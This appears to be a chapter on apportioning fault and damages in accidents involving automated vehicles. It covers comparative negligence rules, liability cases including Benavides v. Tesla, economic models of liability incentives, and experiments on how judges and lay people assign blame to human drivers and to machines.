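For much of the twentieth century, most American states would have awarded her nothing. Under contributory negligence, victims lost their whole claim if any carelessness on their part helped cause the injury. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) explains that critics found this harsh because the victim's carelessness might be minor compared with the defendant's and the victim usually had far less money.

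Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply the old rule, with exceptions. One, called last clear chance, lets a careless victim recover if the defendant had a later opportunity to avoid the accident and missed it. That could help people hit by automated vehicles, since a recording may show that the car had tracked them for several seconds. Washington, D.C., dropped the old rule for pedestrians and cyclists in 2016 but kept it for drivers.

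Most other states have adopted one of these rules:

- Under pure comparative fault, victims recover whatever share belongs to other people, even if they were mostly to blame. California and New York do this.
- Under a 50% bar, victims recover only if their own share is below 50%.
- Under a 51% bar, they recover if their share is 50% or less.

The woman's 10% share of the fault is far below either bar, so she is entitled to $180,000 under all three rules. The rules lead to different results when jurors assign the victim a large share.

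| Her share of the fault | Pure comparative fault | 51% bar | 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% | $98,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the 51% bar, she loses $100,000 if jurors raise her share of the fault from 50% to 51%, although nobody can measure carelessness that finely. People whose behaviour looks strange to jurors are probably the most at risk of being pushed over the bar. Some states also compare the victim's fault with each defendant's separately. In Wisconsin, if jurors had given her 25% and the scaffolder 20%, she could not have collected from the scaffolder.

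How much each defendant pays her depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so the operator owes $140,000 and the scaffolder $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole $180,000 from either, and whichever pays can claim a contribution from the other.

This makes no difference to her until one of them cannot pay. Suppose the scaffolder is bankrupt and uninsured. Several liability leaves her with $140,000, whereas joint and several liability still gives her $180,000, all of it from the operator. Some legislators have looked for a compromise:

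- The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law of 1977, spreads a missing share over everyone else in proportion to their fault. The operator would take on seven-eighths of the scaffolder's $40,000 and she would absorb the remaining eighth, so she would receive $175,000.
- In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as wages and medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $80,000 of her loss was economic, the operator would owe 90% of that and 70% of the other $120,000, or $156,000 in all.

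A robotaxi company will often be the only party with much money, so joint liability would make it cover what small firms outside its control cannot pay. That is a fair complaint, but without joint liability the scaffolder's unpaid share falls on the person least at fault.

### When lawful conduct earns a share

Victims can lose part of their damages without breaking the law, because fault here means failing to take reasonable care for one's own safety. The British Highway Code advises pedestrians to keep to the right where there is no pavement, so that they can see oncoming traffic. Ignoring that advice is not an offence in itself, but a civil court may take it into account. Drivers in Great Britain did not have to wear seat belts until 1983, but in *Froom v. Butcher* (1976) the English Court of Appeal had already decided that people who had not worn one should usually lose 25% of their damages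 if the belt would have prevented the injury altogether.

The carelessness must also have contributed to the harm. If the taxi came up so quickly that the woman could not have moved aside whichever way she was facing, her 10% share should drop to zero. She should also bear no share merely because pushing a trolley along the road is unusual. She had to get past the scaffolding, and an unusual choice is not careless if the alternatives were worse.

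The percentages are rough even when everyone agrees on the facts. In *Jackson v. Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a Scottish country road and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car doing about 50 mph. The driver had seen the bus but not slowed down. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, the appeal court reduced that to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, with two of the five judges dissenting. On a loss of $200,000, she would have received $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000.

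British judges divide the loss by weighing how blameworthy each party was and how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage. A car can do far more harm than a pedestrian, so a driver usually bears more of the loss than an equally careless person on foot. The same should hold for a robotaxi, which is just as heavy.

Courts hold some victims to a lower standard of care. American jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and many courts treat the youngest children as incapable of negligence. In California, that means children under five. The nine-year-old whom a Waymo hit in Santa Monica could bear a share of the fault, but only if a reasonably careful nine-year-old would have crossed differently. German law would assign her none, because since 2002 it has not held children under ten responsible for their part in a collision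 with a motor vehicle unless they acted intentionally.

Jurors judge a person with a physical disability against a careful person with the same disability. A blind pedestrian using a white stick is not at fault for failing to see a robotaxi, and a wheelchair user who takes to the road because the kerb has no ramp has a good defence against a claim of carelessness. But American courts generally hold adults with mental disabilities to the ordinary standard, though some relax it when the disabled person is the victim.

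Traditionally, rescuers recovered in full unless they had been rash, and mistakes made in the excitement of the moment did not count against them. Under comparative fault, many courts now reduce the award for an unreasonable rescue instead of refusing it. If the claim over Johna Story's death on the Arizona motorway had reached a jury, the company could have argued about where she stood and whether drivers could see her. It would have been unlikely to get the award reduced merely because she got out to help.

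### Two lawful manoeuvres: Nilsson v. General Motors

When Oscar Nilsson and the Cruise test car collided in San Francisco in 2017, both were doing something lawful that most drivers do not expect. Nilsson, 27, was lane-splitting, or riding between two lanes of heavy traffic, which California permits but most American states do not. The car, a Chevrolet Bolt, was moving back into the centre lane after abandoning a lane change. A test driver was on board and reached for the wheel at the moment of impact, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*.

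Nilsson said the car then swerved back into his lane and knocked him down. According to the accident report, however, he had come between two vehicles, moved into the centre lane, "glanced the side of the Cruise AV, wobbled and fell over", as quoted in Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018). The police blamed him for the timing of his pass on the right, not for lane-splitting, so the case is a good example of a lawful act done carelessly.

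He sued for negligence, seeking more than $75,000, and his lawyer said General Motors was 100% responsible. Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* described the lawsuit as possibly the first of its kind. GM settled in 2018 on undisclosed terms without admitting fault.

A police officer's opinion about blame does not bind a civil court, and California judges generally keep it from jurors. If jurors had valued Nilsson's loss at $75,000 and put 60% of the fault on him, he would have received $30,000 in California and nothing in a state with a 50% or 51% bar. The percentage would probably have depended on whether they compared the Bolt with a human driver or with another automated system. A careful human who abandons a lane change checks the lane before moving back, but can easily miss a motorcycle in the blind spot. A good automated system watches every side at once, so jurors who compared the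 Bolt with one would have less reason to excuse it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that courts would probably make both comparisons.

### Two people beside a parked car: Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside an SUV parked off Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was approaching in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph. It hit the SUV, which struck the couple, killing Benavides Leon and severely injuring Angulo. According to Quimbee's case brief *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

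Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. The claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings went to a Miami jury. The plaintiffs argued for three changes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists:

- limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, which would have switched it off on that road;
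- cameras to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's own lane.

In August 2025 the jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They assigned none to the couple, who therefore lost none of their damages for standing beside a parked car at night. McGee was no longer a defendant because he had settled with the couple separately, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. But Florida lets jurors assign fault to people who are not parties to the case, so Tesla could still benefit from blaming him.

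According to Tesla's post-trial motion, the jury valued Angulo's loss at $70 million. Dividing the net award for Benavides Leon's death by 0.33 gives a loss of about $59 million.

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

The remaining $86 million or so was McGee's share. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most claims in 2006, so Tesla does not have to cover that share, and the plaintiffs get only what McGee paid in his settlement for it. Few drivers could pay even a small part of $86 million. Under the older rule, Tesla would have owed nearly all of the $129 million.

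The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the total to about $243 million. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so McGee's 67% share of the fault did not reduce them directly, though it may do so indirectly. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, and Tesla (2025) argues that the cap should be based on the award after the reduction for McGee's fault. That would limit punitive damages to about $128 million (three times $42.6 million), a cut of more than a third. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million would stand. Tesla also argues that constitutional due process bars punitive damages greater than the net compensatory award.

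Tesla contends that McGee was the sole cause because he was holding down the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also says that he had not read its warnings, and that liability for reckless drivers will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. Judge Bloom rejected the motion in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, said that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it before it was safe.

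Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber of Commerce argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect the three features, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for threats that did not exist. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre, argues that punitive damages are wrong where a maker followed industry standards and a third party was mostly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages in 2025 over another Autopilot death. The three state attorneys general who also back Tesla propose limiting punitive damages to three times the net compensation if the verdict stands.

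McGee's larger share of the fault is a weak reason to cancel the punitive damages altogether. A company's share of responsibility for a death, whether a third or all of it, doesn't determine whether its conduct was outrageous or merely careless. Judge Bloom had let the punitive damages claim go to trial because she thought jurors could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life in pursuit of profit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

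Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. If McGee would have groped for his phone in any car, none of Tesla's choices about Autopilot made a difference, and Tesla's proper share of the fault was zero. The plaintiffs' answer depends on McGee having relied on Autopilot. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The jurors evidently believed that he relied on it, and an appeals court is reluctant to replace a jury's view of a witness with its own.

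If McGee had been hurt and sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, as Marquette Law School points out. Florida joined those states in 2023, when its legislators barred plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault from recovering damages in most new negligence and product claims.

### One per cent of $10.5 million

A maker's share of the fault can also be very small. Barrett Riley's parents had Tesla mechanics limit his Model S to 85 mph in March 2018, but the 18-year-old went back a few weeks later and had them remove the limit. That May he lost control at 116 mph on a bend in Fort Lauderdale, and he and a passenger died. In 2022 a jury found that Tesla had been negligent about the limiter, valued the loss at $10.5 million and put 1% of the fault on the company, which owed $105,000. WLRN's *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in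 lawsuit* reports that the family's later appeal concerned the car's battery and did not change that figure.

A Florida defendant found 1% at fault could once owe most of the damages. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman's fiancé had rammed her car on a theme park racing ride. The jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%. Disney had to pay everything except her own share, or 86% of $75,000. Tesla would have owed much more under that rule for its 1% of the fault in *Riley* and its 33% in *Benavides*, but legislators had since changed it.

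### Comparing a person with a machine

Jurors can weigh one driver's carelessness against another's, but in a strict liability case they have nothing obvious to compare with the victim's mistake. The California Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly died after his Opel hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway and he was thrown out through the door. His family blamed the door latch. GM wanted to use evidence that he had been drinking and had not used the door lock or the seat belt.

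The court decided that a plaintiff's own carelessness also reduces the award in a strict liability claim. It accepted that a person's negligence and a product's defect differ in kind, but trusted jurors to divide responsibility for the loss fairly between them. Plaintiffs still do not have to prove that the maker was careless, so they keep the main advantage of strict liability.

States disagree about whether ordinary comparative fault reduces a strict liability award. Robertson lists Nebraska, Montana and Nevada among the states where it does not, and Iowa and Washington among those where it does. In the first group, the woman's 10% share of the fault might cost her $20,000 if she sued over how the taxi drove, but nothing if she proved a defect. Some scholars support that result because a company that pays for the consequences of human error has a reason to design for it. Others reply that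 the rule would make driverless cars more expensive and keep human drivers on the road longer. Robertson expects lawyers to fight over which state's law applies, since a car may be sold in one state and crash in another.

The standard of care can decide the outcome before jurors divide the fault. The man who stepped backwards off the kerb to photograph a church was 25 metres in front of a car whose faulty software reacted no faster than a human. If the car is held to the standard of a careful human driver, it did nothing wrong, so the company bears no share of the fault and he receives nothing. If it is held to the standard of a good machine, it should have stopped, and jurors would weigh that failure against his stepping back without looking. If they assigned 60% of the fault to the company and 40% to him, he would recover 60% of his loss.

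Suppose a man carelessly steps into the road 10 metres in front of an autonomous car, which works perfectly but hits him. A strict liability rule makes the company liable, but if jurors compare only mistakes, they would assign him 100% of the fault and cancel the protection that the rule was supposed to provide. Any strict liability rule that allows reductions for the injured person's fault must therefore give some weight to the car's part in the collision, however well it drove.

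In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 applies when an insurer must pay for an accident caused by a self-driving vehicle and the injured person was partly responsible. The court treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. It can then reduce the damages by whatever amount it thinks just, under the same 1945 law that applies to collisions with human drivers. The Act does not define good behaviour for a vehicle, but the careful and competent driver is the obvious comparison. An insurer whose vehicle drove perfectly would argue for a very large reduction, but it probably could not get 100%, because in *Pitts v. Hunt* (1990) the Court of Appeal thought that such a reduction made no sense for someone who is liable at all.

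Under the European Union's new product liability directive, national courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage along with the defect, but they may not reduce it because a third party contributed. If the woman proved that the taxi was defective, the manufacturer would owe her $180,000 and could then pursue the scaffolder under national law. If the scaffolder were bankrupt, the manufacturer would bear the scaffolder's share. Because the directive allows a reduction only for her own fault, behaviour that was merely unusual should not reduce her compensation.

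### After the computer hands over control

Apportionment is hardest when a human and a computer take turns driving. Suppose a Level 3 car is doing 70 mph towards a stranded motorist standing in the lane, and it asks the human to take over. Robertson cites evidence that people need at least two or three seconds just to register that a warning requires action. In three seconds the car covers about 94 metres, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 70. If the warning comes less than about five seconds before the car would reach the motorist, even an alert driver cannot stop in time. Research she cites also found that drivers using Level 1 or 2 automation took up to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than those driving manually.

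In an abstract of their draft statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2023) propose a protected period during the handover in which the human cannot be contributorily negligent as a matter of law, so that juries need not argue about those seconds in every case. If the human in that car was injured, lost $200,000 and received 60% of the blame for reacting late, he would collect $80,000 in California and nothing in a state that bars recovery by a plaintiff who is mostly at fault. Within the protected period he would collect the full $200,000 if the computer had driven negligently.

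Widen and Koopman fit this rule into a scheme of four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The mode and the rules for moving between modes determine whether the human or the computer has the main responsibility for avoiding harm. Supervisory mode covers every Level 2 or Level 3 system that relies on a human being available to help. They explained in the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen* that the line between those levels is arbitrary from the point of view of consumers and regulators.

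A fixed period will sometimes be wrong. It could excuse a driver who saw the danger at once and did nothing, and it could expose one who needed a little longer to make sense of a confusing scene. That seems acceptable for a rule that people can know in advance. A larger problem is that a rule about contributory negligence covers only the driver's own claim. Where each defendant pays only its own share, every percentage point of fault that jurors assign to the driver also reduces what the manufacturer owes the person standing in the lane. To protect that person, legislators would have to stop manufacturers from blaming the driver's conduct during the handover in that person's claim too.

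The proposal would not have changed *Benavides*, since Autopilot had not handed over control and McGee was supposed to be watching throughout. Carmakers argue that in such cases the human is fully responsible. In 2019 the law firm Skadden made a similar argument about an early Tesla death, in which the car hit a lorry at 74 mph. It noted that the driver had missed a seven-second window to avoid the collision, and suggested that his own fault should therefore count.

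Robertson thinks holding the driver fully responsible is wrong both as a description of current law and as policy. Comparative fault already allows jurors to blame the driver and the maker together, as the Miami jury did a year after she wrote. Makers advertise their systems in ways that encourage trust, then rely on drivers to stay alert, which automation makes harder. The maker can foresee that drivers will drift off, and can limit where the system works or check where the driver is looking. It is therefore often the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. She wants courts to judge the human and the machine as one collaborative system, asking how well the maker designed the two to work together as well as whether the driver looked up in time.

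Her argument is most useful against the tendency to blame whichever party made the more familiar mistake. Jurors know what it is like to look at a phone, and may assign a large percentage of fault for it even where an attentive driver could not have avoided the crash. The argument does not absolve drivers, though, and McGee's 67% share of the fault would be hard to call unfair.

Robertson also identifies a problem that no apportionment rule can fix. If the state-of-the-art defence defeats a claim over a rare failure that nobody had foreseen, the maker pays nothing. A driver who was supervising attentively pays nothing either, so the injured person on the road bears the whole loss, even if she did nothing wrong.

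## How liability rules change behaviour, and how people assign blame

Rules about who pays after a collision also affect how much care people take before one. A robotaxi company that expects to pay for injuries will spend more on testing, and a pedestrian who expects to bear the loss may look twice before crossing. Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimises the combined losses from injuries and precautions, including the time a pedestrian loses by waiting at the kerb or walking the long way round.

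Suppose driverless taxis and pedestrians share a street for a year, and each side takes either high or low care. High care costs the taxi company $10,000 in engineering and slower trips, and the pedestrians $5,000 in time and trouble. The figures are invented.

| Company's care | Pedestrians' care | Cost of care | Expected injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
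| Low | High | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| High | Low | $10,000 | $16,000 | $26,000 |
| High | High | $15,000 | $4,000 | $19,000 |

Total cost is lowest when both sides take high care. But each side considers only the costs it bears, so the outcome depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Company's care | Pedestrians' care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Low | High | $25,000 |
| Strict liability, no defence | High | Low | $26,000 |
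| Negligence, court demands high care | High | High | $19,000 |
| Negligence, court accepts low care | Low | High | $25,000 |
| Strict liability, careless victims recover nothing | High | High | $19,000 |

If the court demands high care, the company spends $10,000 to avoid paying for injuries that would cost at least $20,000. The pedestrians then bear the cost of the remaining injuries, so they spend $5,000 to reduce it by $12,000. Strict liability with a defence against careless victims works as well. Pedestrians take care to keep their right to compensation, and the company takes care because it must pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian.

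A court that accepts low care gets the same result as no liability at all. Suppose low care means driving as well as an attentive human, and high care means making full use of the car's sensors and quick reactions. Jurors who apply the careful-human standard would accept low care, so the law would give the company no reason to do better. This is a good argument for the higher machine benchmark, provided the benefits of the extra care outweigh its burdens, as they do on this street.

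The least realistic prediction is that pedestrians who are sure of compensation stop taking care. Compensation doesn't undo an injury, so people have strong reasons to avoid being hit under any liability rule. They are more likely to become careless because they trust an autonomous taxi to stop than because they expect to be compensated.

### Talley's model

The usual economic model assumes that both sides decide how careful to be in the moment. *Automatorts* (2019), an unfinished draft by Columbia law professor Eric Talley, adapts the model to cars whose behaviour is set in advance by their designers. In his version, an encounter between a car and a person can take any of countless paths towards an accident. The designers choose what share of these paths the software can handle, and covering more of them costs more.

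On a path the designers covered, the car always avoids the collision, at no further cost. On any other path, it behaves unpredictably and contributes nothing to safety, so only the pedestrian can prevent an accident. Designers should therefore keep extending the software until the cost of covering one more path equals what it would save, which is

(chance of injury when only the pedestrian takes care × loss) + cost of her care.

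Most lawful but unusual behaviour falls among the cases that designers leave out. Some of these omissions are efficient in this model, because covering every unusual case would cost more than it saved.

Talley tests several liability rules. With no liability, the company covers nothing. Under strict liability without a defence, pedestrians take no care and the company covers more than it should. He notes that several states, including Oklahoma and Pennsylvania, come close to this rule because they do not reduce product claims for the victim's carelessness. Negligence applied to the design and strict liability with a defence against careless victims can each give the company and pedestrians the right incentives.

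Even these rules may need adjusting. Ordinary damages cover the injury but not the precautions pedestrians took to avoid being hit. If the cost of those precautions is considerable, a company may find it cheaper to fall short of the standard and pay the claims. Talley would add that cost to the damages.

Talley thinks it makes almost no sense to ask whether the software took due care while driving, because its responses are fixed before the trip. He would ask whether its designers covered enough situations. Widen and Koopman want to spare injured people from having to investigate the design. The two approaches differ less in their incentives than they seem to, since a company that pays whenever its car drives worse than a careful human can only respond by improving the design.

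The model oversimplifies by treating software as either perfect or useless. The Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica braked hard before the collision. A car can also slow down for anything it fails to identify, which takes much less work than teaching it to recognise every kind of trolley. If designers can partly protect against situations they didn't foresee, fewer omissions are excusable than the model implies.

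### Should careless pedestrians answer for it?

Talley asks what the law should do about a pedestrian who recognises a self-driving car and takes less care because she expects it to adapt to her, and whether she should rely on that or allow for the possibility that the software will fail.

In his model, whether a pedestrian is right to relax depends on whether the software can handle the situation. If it can, her care duplicates what the car does anyway. Suppose better taxis reduced the cost of injuries on the invented street to $6,000 with careless pedestrians and $2,000 with careful ones. Pedestrians would then spend $5,000 on care to prevent $4,000 in injuries. Driverless cars could let people walk with less anxiety, and a court that punished people for relaxing would remove that benefit.

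If the software can't handle the situation, the pedestrian should usually take more care than she would around a human driver, because she can't rely on the car. But she can follow this advice only if she can tell whether the software can handle the situation. Talley finds that when she can't tell, she should take an intermediate amount of care, and the designers should make the software handle more situations than they otherwise would.

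The woman with the trolley has no way of knowing that the taxi's software classifies trolleys as stationary objects, so this gap in the software should not count against her. If jurors reduced awards merely because someone behaved oddly, they would discourage people from walking where they have a right to walk and give companies less reason to prepare for them.

Talley also considers pedestrians who cannot tell whether a car is driving itself, a problem that will become more common as sensors get smaller and are built into the bodywork. These pedestrians have to choose one level of care for all cars, so the best level of care for human drivers to take changes too. For example, someone who has learned that robotaxis stop for pedestrians might step out in front of a human driver who doesn't stop.

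There is little evidence that people have become more careless. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and recorded how people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle reacted to a car that seemed to have no driver. The 67 participants mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross. The study was small, and few people then had learned what to expect from a driverless car.

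Some people do exploit the cars' caution. In San Francisco, protesters disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and in 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo to pester the woman inside. Talley cites a newspaper report of Arizonans attacking test cars with rocks and knives. These incidents are evidence of mischief and hostility, but they reveal little about how carefully most people cross the road. Comparative fault can already deal with someone who jumps in front of a taxi to make it stop. Legislators would need much better evidence before setting a stricter standard of care for everyone walking near a driverless car.

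### Paying damages to the state

When two cars collide, the usual rules create another problem, because each car contributes to the accident and each side suffers a loss. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives an example in which A and B each lose $25,000. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, so each still bears only $25,000 of the accident's $50,000 cost, just as if there were no liability.

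Because A bears only half of the accident losses, A has half the incentive to buy a safer car. Suppose A could spend $1,000 on a better vehicle and reduce the expected number of accidents by 0.025. At $50,000 per accident, the improvement would save $1,250, which is more than it costs. But A would save only $625, and so would keep the old car.

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) proposes that A and B each pay their $25,000 to the state. Each would then bear $50,000, counting their own loss, and A would buy the better car. Each would also think harder about how far to travel. Negligence law could make the cars safe enough, he argues, but their owners would still travel too much, because they would not pay for the harm that even a safe car does to others. Wagner recounts in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles* that Shavell had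 already argued in a 1980 paper that only strict liability affects both how much of an activity people undertake and how carefully they do it.

Shavell thinks advocates of strict manufacturer liability, including Vladeck, Abraham and Rabin, have missed this problem. In his model, manufacturers pay for the harm their cars do to others and pass that cost on to their customers as a fee per mile, but the customers no longer bear their own losses. Customers therefore face $25,000 per accident, the same as they would without liability, so the cars are no safer.

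This conclusion depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. If manufacturers weren't liable, buyers would bear their own losses and so would pay more for a safer model, which would give manufacturers the incentive that liability otherwise provides. If buyers can't judge driving software, which seems likely, manufacturer liability would matter much more. Someone who hires a robotaxi for ten minutes is even less able to judge its safety than someone who buys a car.

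Shavell's rule also has practical problems. Two people could together save $50,000 by hiding a crash from the state, and he relies on the cars' electronic records to prevent this. Injured people would receive no damages, and he expects them to insure themselves. He argues much less strongly for the rule in accidents with pedestrians. When one side suffers nearly all the harm, a company that compensates its victims already pays for almost the whole accident. Strict liability with a defence against careless victims may therefore work reasonably well, and it would give the woman with the trolley her $200,000.

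Strict liability also does better than negligence in a model where people choose between driving and buying an automated car, and the manufacturer decides how much to invest in safety. In that model, making both human drivers and manufacturers strictly liable improves research spending and leads more people to switch to automated cars. Users of automated cars would still pay a third party after an accident, to discourage excessive travel. This result differs from Shavell's partly because he assumes that every car on the road is already automated.

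### Blame when a human and a machine share the driving

All these models assume that courts apply the rules accurately. Psychologists have tested how people assign blame, and the results depend heavily on whether a human was in the driver's seat.

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five studies with colleagues, using short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Cars with shared control had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver was driving correctly until the second driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, human or machine. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine.

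| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of shared car | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Shared cars compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. The car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Stories laid out as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. The same articles, representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

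The gap appeared in every study, but it was smallest in the one whose participants most resembled a jury pool. The participants in the first three studies were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A gap of 2.6 points is statistically reliable with 2,000 participants, but it would hardly change a verdict.

Having a human in the car had a larger effect on how much people blamed the machine. In the second study, participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame for hitting the pedestrian when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was the backup. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its share of the blame by keeping a person in the seat, even if that person made the car no safer.

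Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with the makers of shared-control cars, and that federal safety rules may be needed to make up for it. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when people rarely held carmakers responsible for occupants' injuries because they blamed the driver. They also worry that drivers might learn to leave a machine's error uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame.

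### Blame when nobody is driving

The bias is usually reversed when there is no human in the car. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 trial judges at judicial education conferences. In their first study, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking woman who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had caused an error in either the human driver's vision or the self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges also read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

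On average, the judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. All three of the judges' states have a 51% bar, which prevents a plaintiff who is 51% or more at fault from recovering anything. With the self-driving taxi, 67% of the judges would have let the pedestrian recover something, while 51% would have with the human driver. The human driver's name also affected the result. Judges in two of the states assigned 39% of the fault to a driver called Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. Bonnie's share was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving taxi's.

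A second study asked 436 other judges only how much to award for pain and suffering. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, and the injuries were identical. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 for both. The averages differed because of awards at the extremes. When the taxi drove itself, 6% of the judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% when a human was driving. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure at all, and many wrote that they needed more information.

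Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute the gaps to bias against automated cars. The damages study supports them, because who was driving cannot change how much an injury hurts. The gap in fault is less clearly a bias because, as they acknowledge, a motorist dazzled by a sudden flash has an excuse that does not obviously extend to engineers who had months to test the sensors. Some of the judges may have been applying the higher machine benchmark without being instructed to.

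People blame automated cars even for crashes that somebody else caused. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, reports three experiments on such crashes. Participants paid more attention to the innocent car when it was automated, and so found it easier to imagine what it could have done to avoid the collision. They then held its maker more liable than either a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving simulator study in which participants using an automated driving feature blamed the feature for a crash that another car had clearly caused.

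Zhang and colleagues gave participants six accident stories, and in five of them the automated system received more blame than a human who had done the same thing. Participants blamed the human more in the sixth, which is the most relevant to unusual behaviour because the driver had a chance to anticipate the danger. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people may expect a human to be better at anticipating and adapting. If jurors think so too, they could excuse a robotaxi for driving at full speed past a closed pavement, even though the victim's case depends on holding it to a careful human's ability to read the scene.

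### From experiments to verdicts

Unlike a person reading one page about an invented crash, jurors watch witnesses, hear each side attack the other's experts, receive instructions on the law and argue with one another before they decide. Awad and Levine point out that emotional details and news coverage may also affect real judgments. Jurors see only the cases that neither side was willing to settle, which are unlikely to be typical.

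The verdict in *Benavides* fits more than one theory, though one case can't confirm any of them. The jury assigned the driver the larger share of the fault, as the experiments on shared control would suggest. It also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which fits Marchant and Bazzi's (2020) prediction in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that jurors would be hard on manufacturers and award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts.

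The experiments are better evidence of which mistakes to guard against than of what a jury will award. If both gaps among the judges carried over to real cases, a company would pay roughly 50% more when its taxi drove itself than when a human drove it (52 ÷ 43 × 330 ÷ 256 ≈ 1.56). That estimate combines two different stories and uses averages that a few very large awards pushed up. But even a smaller difference would give a company a reason to keep human drivers after automated taxis had become safer.

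The difference between 43% and 52% can also decide whether an injured person recovers anything, so jurors need to know which standard to use. The judges in the study had to divide the fault without any definition of the care they should expect from a machine. They might accept the glare as an excuse under the careful-human standard, but probably not under the higher machine benchmark. Jurors given neither standard will probably choose for themselves, and two members of the same jury could choose differently.

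Splitting the question, as the girl's lawyers in Santa Monica would prefer, would also make anticipation harder to overlook. In a case about speed and distance, the parties could present the car's movements without revealing who was driving, unless the sensors were in dispute. To guard against hindsight, questions about what the car might have done differently should be limited to precautions available beforehand.

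Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges deliberate longer and explain their reasoning in writing, although they found in an earlier study that written explanations had no effect on judges. Jurors usually give no reasons, so the wording of the question matters even more for them.

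## Delivery robots, chatbots and software agents

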